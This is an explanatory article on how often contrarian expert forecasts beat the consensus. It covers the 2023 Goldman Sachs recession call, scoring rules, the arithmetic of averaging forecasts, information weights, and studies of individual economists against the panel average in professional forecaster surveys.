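# How often contrarian expert forecasts beat the consensus, and when

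## What counts as a contrarian forecast, and as beating the consensus

A contrarian forecast is far from what most other forecasters of the same thing expect at the time. In economics, finance, politics and parts of science, many people forecast the same quantities, and organisations publish the average of their forecasts as the consensus. The consensus is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, so it is hard to know what to make of a well-informed person who thinks it is wrong.

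At the end of 2022 most Wall Street economists expected the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises to push the United States into recession the following year. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the chance of a recession at 35%, against an average of 65% among Wall Street forecasters, and admitted that his forecast was "out-of-consensus" (Daniel, 2022, *Goldman Sachs economists keep doubling down on their call*). His team's reason was that companies were responding to higher rates by withdrawing job openings instead of dismissing workers, which one member of the team said had never happened before (Vanham, Meyer and Murray, 2022, *Goldman Sachs sees only a 35% chance of a recession*). There was no recession in 2023, and in December Fortune (2023) noted that the economy had not been close to one, although the consensus odds had stayed at 65% for most of the year.

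Hatzius was nearer than the average forecaster on that question. Probability forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Hatzius scored about 0.12, and the average forecaster's 65% scored about 0.42. But growth was also stronger than Goldman had forecast, as Hatzius acknowledged in a 2024 note summarised in *Markets keep humbling analysts by proving them wrong* (Pringle, 2024). The note also reviewed five years of forecasts. Goldman had rightly dissented in the spring of 2020, when most forecasters missed the speed of the coming recovery, but had missed the inflation of 2021 along with everybody else. The 2023 call therefore does not settle whether Hatzius forecasts better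 than the panel. A third question is whether taking his forecast into account would have improved on the panel's average.

### The consensus and the group behind it

A consensus forecast is the mean or the median of a stated group's forecasts. If five economists put the chance of a recession at 10%, 60%, 65%, 65% and 70%, the mean is 54% and the median is 65%, because the one low answer pulls down the mean but not the median. A sixth economist who said 50% would be only 4 points below that mean but 15 points below that median, and so would look somewhat contrarian only if the consensus were the median. A single publication may use both measures. The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022), a quarterly poll that drew on 38 forecasters in that round, gives medians for growth and unemployment but means for the risk of a shrinking economy.

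The choice between median and mean also affects accuracy, mostly when a group includes some extreme answers. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *AIA Forecaster*, using several hundred questions about world events. Among members of the public, the median had a Brier score of 0.145 and the mean 0.159. Among superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, the scores were almost equal (0.111 and 0.112).

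A market price can also serve as a consensus. If a contract that pays one dollar in a recession trades at 65 cents, traders collectively put the chance of a recession at roughly 65%.

Whether a forecast is contrarian depends on the reference group, the set of forecasters whose consensus it is compared with. The 65% in the Hatzius story came from the median forecaster in Bloomberg's survey, according to Institutional Investor (2023), which described Goldman's position as only "a little contrarian". A Wall Street Journal survey of October 2022 had a similar average, 63%, but the individual answers varied widely. Carson Group, an investment firm, found that of 58 economists, 11 put the chance of recession above 80%, 22 between 60% and 80%, 17 between 40% and 60%, and 8 below 40%, where Hatzius's 35% would have fallen. In the Philadelphia Fed survey, which lists Hatzius among its recent participants,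 the median forecaster expected the economy to grow slightly in every quarter of 2023, and the average risk of a contraction in any given quarter was between 44% and 49%. A single quarter of contraction is not a recession, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but doubting a recession was hardly dissent in that group. Inside Goldman, the 35% was the economists' house view, and the chief executive, David Solomon, disagreed with it because he expected a recession.

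### Measuring the distance, and fixing it in advance

A forecast's distance from the consensus means little unless we know how much the group disagrees. Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, therefore divides each forecaster's distance from the group mean by the spread of the group's forecasts. Suppose a panel's mean growth forecast is 2%, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of half a percentage point. A forecast of 3% is two standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation were a full point, the same forecast would be only one standard deviation away. The Wall Street Journal answers had a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points, judging by the bands, so an answer of 35% was about one and a half standard deviations below the mean, which is unusual but not extreme.

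Clements also counts disagreement about how economic variables move together. Suppose the panel expects consumption and investment to rise and fall together, and two forecasters each differ from the panel by one unit on both. The first forecasts both higher than the panel does, while the second forecasts one higher and the other lower. On each variable taken separately, they are equally far from the panel. Once the measure accounts for a strong correlation between the variables (0.9 in Clements's illustration), the first forecaster's distance falls to about 1.0 and the second's rises to about 4.5, because the second also disagrees with the panel about how the variables are related.

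This measure's great strength is that it doesn't depend on what happened afterwards. The 58 economists' estimates ranged from below 40% to above 80%, so someone was going to look prescient whatever happened. If the recession had arrived, newspapers would have quoted the 11 at the top. A researcher who waits for the outcome and then looks for dissenters who were right will find a win rate of 100%, because the sample excludes those who were wrong. The Hatzius case at least avoids the worst of this bias, since Vanham and colleagues and Daniel recorded the dissent before 2023 began, but people still remember it because the forecast proved right.

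Larry Summers, the former US Treasury Secretary, looks right or wrong depending on which of his forecasts a study counts. In early 2021 he warned of inflationary pressures not seen in a generation, and inflation then surged. In June 2022, as The American Prospect recounts, he said that containing it would take five years of unemployment above 5%, or a shorter period at a higher rate. Semafor's *Larry Summers is still concerned* (2023) reported that a year later the job market was still strong and inflation was apparently cooling. A study that chose its contrarians by their best-known success would include the first forecast and omit the second.

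A study must also fix the group, the question and the source of the answer beforehand. Statistical agencies revise growth figures for years, sometimes after changing their methods. Clements scores forecasters against the estimates available soon after the quarter they were forecasting, because nobody could have foreseen the later revisions.

A forecaster who is always far from the group is also different from one who departs from it once. Clements followed 50 forecasters through the Philadelphia Fed's survey between 1990 and 2017 and ranked them by their average distance from the rest. Those who stood furthest out in the first half of the period tended to do so in the second. They also tended to be less accurate, the opposite of what one would expect if they stood apart because they had better information.

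This finding is about forecasters' habits, though, and doesn't fully apply to single forecasts. A forecaster who has predicted a slump every year for a decade tells us little by predicting another. When someone who is normally near the middle moves two standard deviations away, they have presumably changed their mind for a reason, but the move will barely change their career average. Hatzius falls somewhere between these cases. He was against the consensus in 2020 and 2022, with it in 2021, and against it again for 2024, when Institutional Investor reported a 15% chance of recession from Goldman and 50% from the median forecaster.

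### Closer once, better over time, or worth adding

In press reports and histories of famous predictions, the test is nearly always whether a dissenter came closer on one question. This provides some evidence, but not much. Hatzius put the chance of recession at 35% and the panel put it at 65%, so a year without one had a 65% probability on his figure and 35% on the panel's. The absence of a recession in 2023 therefore favours his figure by a little less than two to one.

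Counting such wins over many questions gives a win rate, the share of questions on which the dissenter's forecast scores better than the consensus. The win rate can also mislead. Suppose the consensus gives a 70% chance to each of ten events, a dissenter calls all ten certain, and seven happen. The dissenter wins seven of the ten questions but has the worse average Brier score, 0.30 against 0.21, because the score penalizes confident misses heavily. The dissenter is also badly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on for their other probabilities. Someone who quotes the historical frequency of recessions every January can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything specific about the coming year.

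To learn whether a person is more accurate over a long record, researchers need panels that identify the same individual from one round to the next. *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, a review of the older literature, points out that the Philadelphia Fed's survey releases individual forecasts, while some other panels give researchers only the consensus. The record also has to be long. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, give the example of a sports league in which home teams win 60% of games. There is a 37% chance that home teams win no more than half of ten games, so a forecaster who sensibly backs them every time can easily look useless. The questions have to be comparable too. People who answered a survey early in 2008 made enormous errors in forecasting investment a year ahead, which reflects the financial crisis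 more than their skill. Clements therefore divides each error by the typical error of everyone who answered in the same round. The adjusted errors show signs that the more accurate forecasters stayed more accurate, at least for forecasts of the current quarter, whereas the unadjusted errors show none.

A dissenter can lose on both these counts and still improve the average. Budescu and Chen measure this by scoring the crowd with and without a given person and taking the difference. In one study, they applied the method to professional forecasts of European inflation, and also compared each forecaster's own score with that of an uninformed person who gives every range of inflation the same probability. The 76 forecasters with at least ten predictions divide as follows.

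| | Improved the crowd's average | Worsened it |
|---|---|---|
| Own score above the uninformed level | 20 | 2 |
| Own score below it | 15 | 39 |

The 15 forecasters in the lower left did worse on their own than if they had assigned equal probability to every outcome, yet including them made the crowd's forecast more accurate. Some helped early and less later, while others did the reverse. Most poor forecasters, 39 of them, made the average worse.

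Studies of forecast combination approach the same issue by blending two forecasts and checking whether the blend beats the better one. Alur and colleagues blended forecasts from a system built on large language models with prices from a prediction market. Over 1,610 questions, the system was less accurate than the market, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111. The blend still beat the market alone, so the system's forecasts evidently contained information that the market prices did not.

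Blending a dissenting forecast with the consensus does not always improve on the consensus. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of four language models against market prices, a blend that gave the models only a fifth of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market's 0.176. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) tests a market as the dissenter against an established combination of flu models. The best blend gave the market 18% of the weight and cut the error score from 1.885 to 1.873, a difference well within chance, even though the researchers chose the weight knowing the outcomes.

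Such blends in effect estimate an information weight: how far the outcome lies, on average, from the consensus towards the dissent, as a fraction of the gap between them. If the consensus is 2%, the dissenter says 4%, and in cases like this the outcome averages 2.5%, the information weight is a quarter. The dissenter will usually lose to the consensus, but a sensible person should still move their forecast a quarter of the way towards the dissenter's. A dissenter's chance of winning is therefore a separate matter from whether the dissent should change anyone's mind, and most published win rates measure only the first.

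### The consensus before and the consensus after

Economists answer a forecasting survey without seeing each other's answers, so the latest consensus they can look up is from the previous round, and it can be far from the new one. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey of late 2022, the median forecast for growth in 2023 was 0.7%, down from 1.3% three months earlier, and the average estimated risk of a contraction in the second quarter of 2023 had jumped from 37% to 49%. An economist who forecast 1.3% growth in that round would have repeated the last published consensus and unknowingly dissented from the new one. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) also shows a large change, with forecast growth for the current quarter at 2.6%, up from 1.6% in the previous survey.

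McNees (1992), in *The uses and abuses of 'consensus' forecasts*, objected that most studies until then had compared individuals with the average from the same round, which pools the whole panel's latest information and which no individual could have used when forecasting. The earlier consensus, which forecasters did have, was much less accurate, though McNees found a few individuals who generally did even worse. A newer consensus is not always more accurate. For 2023, the older consensus of 1.3% was closer than the newer one because growth ended up well above both.

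The fair benchmark depends on the purpose of the comparison. A reader who receives the survey on publication day already has the new average, so they can reasonably expect a dissenter to beat it. The earlier consensus is a better benchmark for judging what a forecaster added to public knowledge at the time, although forecasters may look better against it simply because they have read three more months of news.

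Market prices largely remove the difficulty, because a forecaster can read the price at the moment of forecasting. But they create another, because the forecaster may then rely on the price. On a small set of market-based questions, Alur and colleagues ran their system with and without access to the price. It scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it, against 0.096 for the price alone (lower is better), so part of the better result came from information already in the consensus.

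## The arithmetic of disagreeing with an average

An average forecast has an advantage over the individual forecasters even if none of them knows anything about the subject. Suppose four people forecast 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the outcome is 5. Their mean, 3, misses by 2, so its squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 16, 9, 4 and 1, which average 7.5. The difference, 3.5, equals the variance of the four forecasts, which is their average squared distance from their mean.

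The same relation holds for any group and any outcome. If x is one person's forecast, m the group's mean and y the outcome, the person's error is x − y = (x − m) + (m − y). Squaring both sides gives

(x − y)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

When we average this over the whole group, the middle term disappears, because the distances above the mean and below it cancel out. Rearranging what is left gives

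squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the forecasts

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, credit this identity, the diversity prediction theorem, to Page. A variance is never negative, so the mean never does worse than the individuals do on average, but it can do worse than some of them. In the example, the outlier who said 6 missed by 1 and beat the mean, and the person who said 3 tied with it.

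Reia and Fontanari (2020) argue in *Wisdom of crowds* that the identity does not imply that more disagreement makes a better average, because nobody can change the variance while holding the individual errors fixed. If the fourth person had said −2 instead of 6, the variance would still have been 3.5, but the average individual error would have risen to 19.5, and the mean, now 1, would have had a squared error of 16. Reia and Fontanari also found that in the Philadelphia Fed's survey, wider disagreement about GDP went with larger errors in the average, probably because some quarters are harder to forecast.

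At most half the group can beat the median. If the outcome is above the median, everyone at or below the median is at least as far from the outcome as the median is, and the same argument applies if the outcome is below it. But a majority can beat the mean. If four people forecast 2, 2, 2 and 10 and the outcome is 2, the mean is 4, and three of the four beat it. The mean still does better than the average individual (a squared error of 4 against 16), but only because the fourth person's error is so large. This happens with real panels too. The mean beat most of the panel in only 67% of the 15,455 survey questions that Siqueira Neto and Fontanari checked, and Reia and Fontanari report one question on which about 85% of the forecasters beat the mean.

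The identity applies directly to probability forecasts, because the Brier score is a squared error. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that averaging has the same kind of advantage under the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, derive exact versions of the identity for several such measures.

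### Bracketing and correlated errors

Averaging helps most when forecasts err on both sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call bracketing. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, give an example where the truth is 100. If two people say 110 and 120, their average is 115, which misses by 15, the same error you would expect from picking one of them at random. If they say 110 and 80, their individual errors are still 10 and 20, but their average is 95, which misses by only 5. Larrick and Soll found that many people assume an average is only as accurate as the average person in it.

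A forecast can therefore be much less accurate than another and still reduce the error when the two are averaged. If the truth is 100 and the first forecast is 110, averaging in a second forecast helps when it is closer to the truth, or when it is on the opposite side of the truth and less than three times as far away. A second forecast of 70 gives an average of 90, which is as wrong as 110. If the second forecast gets only a quarter of the weight, it can be up to seven times as far away on the opposite side before it increases the error.

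If errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, half of all pairs would bracket the truth, but bracketing is less common in practice. When Herzog and Hertwig asked students to guess the dates of historical events, only about 18% of pairs did so. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) attributes the tendency of forecasters of the same series to miss on the same side to their overlapping information and similar methods. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, compared 1,229 pairs of forecasters of American GDP and found a negative correlation between their errors in just one pair. Most correlations were strongly positive, and few were below 0.4.

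Suppose each of n forecasters has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The sum of their errors then contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of their mean:

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With 40 forecasters and no correlation, the variance of the mean is a fortieth of an individual's, and its typical error is about 16% of an individual's. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance is still 80.5% of an individual's and the typical error 90%. The 40 forecasters are then equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding another thousand would make almost no difference, because averaging does not reduce the shared error, whose variance is ρs².

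Errors that the forecasters share don't show up in their disagreement. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the forecasts around their mean is about 0.44 of an individual's typical error, while the typical error of the mean is about 0.90. The consensus's typical error is therefore about twice the spread of the forecasts, which makes it easier for someone outside that spread to be right.

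### The midpoint rule

If the consensus forecast for growth is 2% and a dissenter says 4%, the dissenter will be closer only if growth turns out above 3%. In general, a dissenter at distance d from the consensus is closer only if the outcome is more than d/2 away from the consensus in the dissenter's direction. The dissenter can beat the consensus without being accurate, since the 4% forecast would be closer whether growth was 3.1% or 9%.

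To turn this into a win rate, suppose the consensus is unbiased and its errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the dissenter has no information the consensus lacks. The chance that the outcome lies past the midpoint is then

1 − Φ(d/2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. This comes to about 40% for a dissent at half of σ, 31% at 1σ, 16% at 2σ and 7% at 3σ.

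A dissenter who chose a direction by coin toss and stood 1σ from the consensus would beat it nearly a third of the time. A few wins are therefore poor evidence of insight, and we should expect a bold forecaster without insight to win less than half the time.

σ is the typical error of the consensus, whereas studies usually measure dissent against the spread of the panel's forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5 between forecasters, the two are about equal, and an uninformed dissenter two standard deviations outside the panel wins 16% of the time. If the correlation is 0.8, the same dissenter is only about 1σ away and wins 31% of the time. An ordinary panel member who stands one standard deviation from the mean, with no special knowledge, then has a win rate of about 40%. High correlations make individuals look better against the consensus because the consensus itself is hardly better than they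 are.

### When a losing dissent improves the forecast

Most dissenters presumably know something, so the outcome tends to lie some way towards them. With an information weight of β, its distance from the consensus is βd plus whatever error remains. Let σ now be the standard deviation of that remaining error. The dissenter still needs the outcome to pass d/2, and the chance of this is

Φ((β − ½)d/σ)

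With β at zero, this is the same as the previous formula. The table gives the win rate for other values.

| Distance of dissent | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 1σ | 31% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 2σ | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| 3σ | 7% | 23% | 50% | 77% | 93% |

A dissenter wins more often than not only if β is above one half. Moving further from the consensus raises the dissenter's win rate if β is above one half and lowers it if β is below. But giving the dissent some weight can improve the consensus whenever β is above zero. Take β = 0.25 and d = 2σ. The outcome is then centred 0.5σ from the consensus and 1.5σ from the dissent. Adding the remaining variance of σ² to the square of each distance gives a mean squared error of 1.25σ² for the consensus and 3.25σ² for the dissent. A blend that moves a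 quarter of the way to the dissent has a mean squared error of σ². The blend's error is a fifth lower than the consensus's, even though the dissenter loses 69% of the time and has more than twice the consensus's mean squared error.

Giving the dissenter too much weight can make a forecast worse than the consensus. A blend that gives the dissenter a weight of w has a mean squared error of (β − w)²d² + σ², so it beats the consensus only if w is between zero and 2β. In the example, moving halfway to the dissenter would be no better than ignoring them, and moving further would be worse.

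What determines β is the dissenter's accuracy and how far their errors resemble the consensus's. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give the standard formula for the best weights on two unbiased forecasts. If the dissenter's typical error is k times that of the consensus, and the correlation between their errors is r, the weight on the dissenter is

β = (1 − rk) / (1 + k² − 2rk)

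This weight exceeds one half only if k is below 1, meaning the dissenter is more accurate than the consensus. It is above zero whenever r is less than 1/k. Suppose a dissenter's typical error is 1.5 times the consensus's (k = 1.5). If their errors are independent, the dissenter should get 31% of the weight, and the blend's typical error is 17% lower than that of the consensus alone, even though the dissenter would beat the consensus only about 37% of the time. If the correlation is 0.7, the best weight is slightly negative, because this dissenter mostly makes the consensus's mistakes on a larger scale. Huang and colleagues note that in larger groups, too, the best weights favour people who are accurate and whose judgments have little correlation, or ideally a negative one, with those of the rest of the crowd.

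Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, show that when two people's errors are independent, a rational person gives some weight even to the less accurate opinion. Someone whose adviser has a third of their own error variance should give the advice 75% of the weight. Imperfect weights can still improve accuracy. Suppose two people are equally accurate, but one mistakenly believes their own error variance is a third of the other's and gives the advice only 25% of the weight. That person still reduces their error variance by 37.5%, compared with 50% for a plain average.

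Estimating β is harder. Economists say that one forecast encompasses a second if the best blend of the two gives the second no weight, and *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998) uses this definition. The Economics Network describes two regressions that test for this. The Fair-Shiller test regresses past outcomes on both forecasts to see whether each still contributes when the other is included, while the Chong-Hendry test checks whether one forecast helps explain the other's errors. To estimate β itself, one can regress the consensus's past errors on the gap between the dissent and the consensus and take the slope.

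Estimates of the best weights are unreliable when the record is short. Elliott took 9,015 groups of three forecasters, estimated the best weights from the first two-thirds of their shared record, and tested them on the last third. The plain average did better in that test in more than half of the groups, although the estimated weights necessarily beat it on the data they came from. Huang and colleagues note that estimates are especially unstable when two forecasters are about equally accurate and their errors are highly correlated, as is usual on an economic panel.

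β can also change. Candelon and Roccazzella (2024), in *Evaluating Inflation Forecasts in the Euro Area*, estimated the best weights for nine forecasts of euro-area inflation and interpreted each weight as the independent information in that forecast. The European Central Bank's forecast had the largest weight on average from 2009 to 2021, but once they added 2022, its weight was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A weight learned in calm years may therefore be badly wrong in the unusual ones, when a reader is most likely to want a second opinion.

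### What a hit or a miss tells us about a probability

Counting wins works even worse for probabilities. Suppose the consensus gives an event a 5% chance and a dissenter gives it 30%. The dissenter is closer if the event happens and further away if it doesn't. If the true chance is 30%, the dissenter is exactly right but will still lose on seven questions out of ten. Over many such questions, however, the dissenter would have the better average Brier score, 0.21 compared with 0.27 for the consensus.

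A better measure is the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasters gave to what happened, which shows how strongly the outcome favours one over the other. If the event happens, the dissenter's 30% against the consensus's 5% gives a ratio of 6 to 1 in the dissenter's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 70 to 95, or 0.74 to 1, which slightly favours the consensus. About six misses therefore cancel one hit. MacKay explains that these ratios are also gambling returns. A dissenter who bet the optimal share of their money at the consensus's odds would have six times as much after a hit and 74% as much after a miss.

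How much a reader should change their mind depends on their initial confidence in the dissenter. Someone who thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would be 86% confident in the dissenter after a hit and 42% after a miss. Someone who had given the dissenter a 10% chance of being right would go to 40% after a hit and just under 8% after a miss. This second reader should have given the event a 7.5% chance, with the dissenter's 30% getting a tenth of the weight. For the next similar event, they should say 15% after a hit and about 7% after a miss. A single miss is therefore almost no reason to stop listening to someone who gives unlikely events a 30% chance, but a long run of misses is a reason to stop.

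If the dissenter's 30% is right, nine or ten independent questions will typically produce evidence of 20 to 1 in their favour. If the consensus's 5% is right, reaching 20 to 1 the other way takes about 15 questions, because each event that doesn't happen favours the consensus only slightly. Individual records vary, so after 20 questions a judge who backs whichever forecaster the evidence favours will be wrong about 8% of the time if the consensus is right, and 4% of the time if the dissenter is. After 30 questions, those error rates fall to about 2% and 3%.

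This case is easy because 5% and 30% are far apart. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation from the forecasting platform Metaculus, compared a forecaster who always knew the true probability with one who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average. The perfect forecaster lost 24% of the 50-question tournaments, even though the simulation assumed that the questions were independent. Twenty questions about whether twenty countries will have a recession next year may amount to only a few independent ones, since one global shock could settle most of them. Collecting answers can also be slow, since a question that comes up only once a year takes 30 years to produce 30 of them.

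Such a comparison can also favour a forecaster who is wrong. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example in which rain depends on the toss of a fair coin, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 10%. A good test should rank the first higher, although neither is right. The 5% and 30% forecasts could also both be wrong. If such events happen 15% of the time, the evidence favours neither forecaster much on average. But after 100 independent questions, chance will more often than not have led it to favour one of them by more than 100 to 1, and each is about equally likely to be the one favoured. A blend that gives the dissenter 40% of the weight would be exactly 15%, and would have a better expected score than either forecaster.

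## How often individual economists beat the panel average

American economists have answered the same quarterly survey since 1968, so researchers can compare individual forecasters with the average over many years. Between a fifth and a third of the forecasters usually beat the average on any one economic variable, but almost none beat it across many variables and many years.

### The panels

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, ran the Survey of Professional Forecasters until 1990, when the Philadelphia Fed took it over. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) report in *Surveys of Professionals* that about 40 people take part in each round, near the middle of the quarter. They forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and other variables for the current quarter, the next four quarters, and the current and following years.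 When the Philadelphia Fed asked about their methods, most said they started from a computer model and adjusted its results by judgment.

Most panel members come from business. *Twenty-Two Years of the NBER-ASA Quarterly Economic Outlook Surveys* (Zarnowitz and Braun, 1992) reports that during the 1970s about a third or more worked in manufacturing and a fifth or more in finance, while only about 7% were academics. Members stay for an average of 15 quarters, according to *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025), so a typical individual record is less than four years long, although one forecaster answered 125 times.

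The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999. Just under 60 institutions, most of them in the euro area, forecast inflation, growth and unemployment up to five years ahead. Both central banks keep individual answers anonymous but give each forecaster a code number, which lets researchers track its answers across rounds.

Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a commercial newsletter, polls more than 50 economists every month from investment banks, other companies, consulting firms and universities, and researchers can rank them by name. Blue Chip's *Strong Q3, But Sharp Slowdown Expected Just Ahead* (2023) reports that the panel raised its average forecast for 2023 growth in almost every survey that year, eventually to 2.2%. An economist who forecast 2.2% in January would probably have been a contrarian then but in the middle of the panel by the end of the year.

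### The share who beat the average

Panel members miss rounds, so it would be unfair to compare someone who answered only in calm years with an average that also covers turbulent ones. Zarnowitz (1982), in *The Accuracy of Individual and Group Forecasts from Business Outlook Surveys*, studied 79 forecasters who had answered at least 12 of the 42 American surveys between 1968 and 1979. He divided each person's root mean square error, a measure of typical error, by that of the group average over the rounds that person had answered. A ratio below 1 means that the person beat the average. He made this comparison for six variables at five horizons, or 30 combinations.

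| Variable | Share of forecasters who beat the average | Range across the five horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of GNP in current dollars | 20% | 13–35% |
| Real growth | 22% | 18–27% |
| Spending on durable goods | 24% | 19–31% |
| Inflation | 26% | 11–37% |
| Unemployment | 29% | 8–42% |
| Change in business inventories | 33% | 29–38% |

Overall, about 26% of individual economists beat the panel average. Most of the others did only slightly worse, with a mean ratio of about 1.1. The best ratios in each comparison were between 0.7 and 0.9, and the worst were between 1.4 and 2.2.

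The average had its largest advantage in forecasts of the current quarter, where the mean ratio for unemployment was 1.43. Zarnowitz suggested that forecasters have more independent information about the near future, so averaging their forecasts helps more. Another likely reason is that some forecasters had not used the latest monthly figures. A forecast based on outdated figures can look contrarian even when the forecaster has no unusual view of the economy.

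Zarnowitz and Braun later extended the comparison to 1990, with 111 people who had answered at least ten surveys. The group average was more accurate than about 75% of them, a share that changed little between the 1970s and the 1980s. Even so, at least about half of the individual forecasters were more accurate on growth and inflation than the University of Michigan's econometric model, which had one of the longest records of any forecasting service.

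McNees found that a slightly higher share of individuals, about a third, beat the consensus on any one variable. But each individual did relatively poorly on some variable, which the consensus cannot do because it is an average. These figures all compare forecasters with the average from the same round. The earlier consensus, which forecasters could have seen, was easier to beat.

Bauer, Eisenbeis and colleagues (2003), economists at the Atlanta Fed, gave each set of forecasts from the Blue Chip panel a single score for accuracy across many variables. They found that the consensus did better than every individual forecaster, although several came close. Gongloff (2003) reported in *Who's got the clearest crystal ball?* that the consensus was more accurate than 69% of the other forecasts between 1986 and 2001. About 31% of individual forecasts therefore beat it, but none of the 104 forecasters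 had a higher score over the whole period. The Mortgage Bankers Association scored 67% and Macroeconomic Advisers, a research firm, scored 66.6%.

Joel Prakken, the chairman of Macroeconomic Advisers, told Gongloff the firm had concluded that it consistently beat the consensus. It may have done so on the variables it cared about most and still scored lower overall. The ranking also mixed long records with short ones. Some of those ranked objected that the upper ranks included Security Pacific National Bank, which had forecast only from 1986 to 1992, and Pennzoil, which had forecast for even less time.

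The consensus's advantage can change over time. Ferderer and Freedman (2017) report that Blue Chip members' growth forecasts became much more alike over about two decades, and that their long-range average became significantly less accurate. Ferderer and Freedman attribute this to herding, with members stating forecasts closer to the consensus than their own information supported.

### Habitual contrarians

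These shares don't show whether the people who beat the average were the ones who disagreed with it most. The best evidence on this is again from Clements, who found that habitual contrarians on the Philadelphia Fed's panel tended to be less accurate. The study covered 107 surveys and 50 forecasters, who each answered at least 31 of the surveys and 55 on average. Clements used their forecasts of consumption, investment and output for the current quarter and for the same quarter a year later.

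People whose forecasts were, on average, far from the panel in the first half of the period tended to be far from it in the second half too. The rank correlation was about 0.55 at both horizons. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.) People who were far from the panel on the current quarter also tended to be far from it on the year ahead, with a correlation of 0.79.

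Forecasters who were further from the consensus also tended to have larger errors. The correlation between their rankings by distance and by error was about 0.92 for the current quarter and about 0.8 for the year ahead.

One possible explanation is that contrarians have good information but overreact to it. Clements tested this by correcting each person's forecasts using that person's own record. If someone's high forecasts had regularly been too high, the correction lowered the next high one. Except for the first few forecasts, which Clements needed to start the method, the correction used only outcomes already known at the time, so the forecasters could have applied it themselves. It made the year-ahead forecasts of output about 10% more accurate on average. The contrarians were still less accurate after the correction, but the correlations fell to about 0.74 for the current quarter and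 0.43 for the year ahead. Misusing information therefore explains only part of their inaccuracy, though more of it at the longer horizon. Some may also have had reasons to stand out that were unrelated to accuracy.

Contrarians' forecasts can contain useful information even when distance from the consensus correlates strongly with error. Forecasters further from the consensus will have larger errors whenever the information weight of their dissents is below one half. Clements's result is a good reason not to replace the consensus with a habitual contrarian's forecast. But Clements did not estimate how much each forecaster would add to the average, so we can't tell from this result whether the contrarian should get a small weight.

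Clements's adjustment for difficult periods, which divides each error by the typical error in the same round, may also disadvantage some dissenters. Rich and Tracy (2024) point out in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* that this kind of adjustment is asymmetric. Suppose the panel's average squared error is 0.5 in a calm quarter and 2 in a volatile one, while a dissenter's is 2 in the calm quarter and 0.5 in the volatile one. Their total squared errors are the same, but the dissenter's adjusted scores are 4 and 0.25, which average about 2.1, against 1 for the panel. Someone who is often wrong in calm times and right in a crisis will look worse on the adjusted measure than on the raw one.

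### Whether past winners keep winning

The minority of forecasters who beat the average would be more useful if they were the same people each time. To check whether they were, Zarnowitz and Braun ranked the forecasters in every survey from near 0 (best) to 100 (worst). A typical person's ranks spanned 85 to 90 points over time, with a standard deviation of 26 to 28. Random ranks would have had a standard deviation of about 29. Knowing who made a forecast was therefore very little help in predicting how it would rank in a particular quarter.

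Over many quarters, however, forecasters differed by more than luck would explain. Their average ranks had a standard deviation of 9 to 12 points. Luck alone would have produced about 5 points if everyone had answered 28 surveys, the sample average, and 8 or 9 if everyone had answered only ten, the minimum. Those who forecast one variable well also tended to forecast others well. In Zarnowitz's earlier sample, the average rank correlation between variables was 0.36.

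D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, tested the role of luck more formally. They randomly reassigned the forecasts in each round of the American survey among that round's respondents, and repeated this many times to estimate how good the best record and how bad the worst would look if everyone had equal ability. The best real forecasters were hardly better than the luckiest simulated ones, but a small group did worse than bad luck could explain.

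Later work has found more skill. Rich and Tracy describe a 2023 study in which Hounyo and Lahiri objected to shuffling forecasts independently, because shocks hit all forecasters at once and each person's errors are related from quarter to quarter. With a method that preserved both features, Hounyo and Lahiri found systematic differences in ability throughout the American panel, not only at the bottom.

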